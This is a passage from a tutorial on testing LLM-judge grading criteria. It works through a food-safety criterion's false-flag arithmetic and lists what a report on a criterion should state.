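| Reserve it as a safeguard | The criterion matters and the judge catches violations, but ordinary responses seldom contain any |
| Drop it | Satisfying it doesn't improve a strong response |

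The rewritten chicken criterion fits the third row. If the product sends 10,000 replies a day and 0.1% are dangerous, the judge will catch about nine of the ten dangerous replies and wrongly flag about 50 safe ones. Having a person read those 59 replies a day is reasonable because a dangerous one could give someone food poisoning. If no wording or judge had worked, the developer would still have needed another way to check for undercooked chicken.

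### What to report about a criterion

A report on a criterion should let a reader see whether low variance came from the judge or the sample. It should state:

- the exact wording of the criterion, the judge model, its instructions and how it combines repeated runs
- where the responses came from, which models wrote them and how many passed
- the number of triggering cases of each kind, and whether they were natural, edited or the work of a red team
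- who supplied the gold verdicts, and how many edits they rejected
- sensitivity for each kind of violation, with the number of cases and an interval
- the false-flag rate on ordinary responses and, separately, on safe responses that resemble violations
- repeat noise among the triggering cases alone
- how many responses the judge refused to grade, and how the analysis counted them
- the estimated trigger rate in ordinary use, or an upper limit if no violations turned up
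- whether the criterion serves for ranking, as a training reward or as a safeguard
- the date of the last test, and which models' responses it covered
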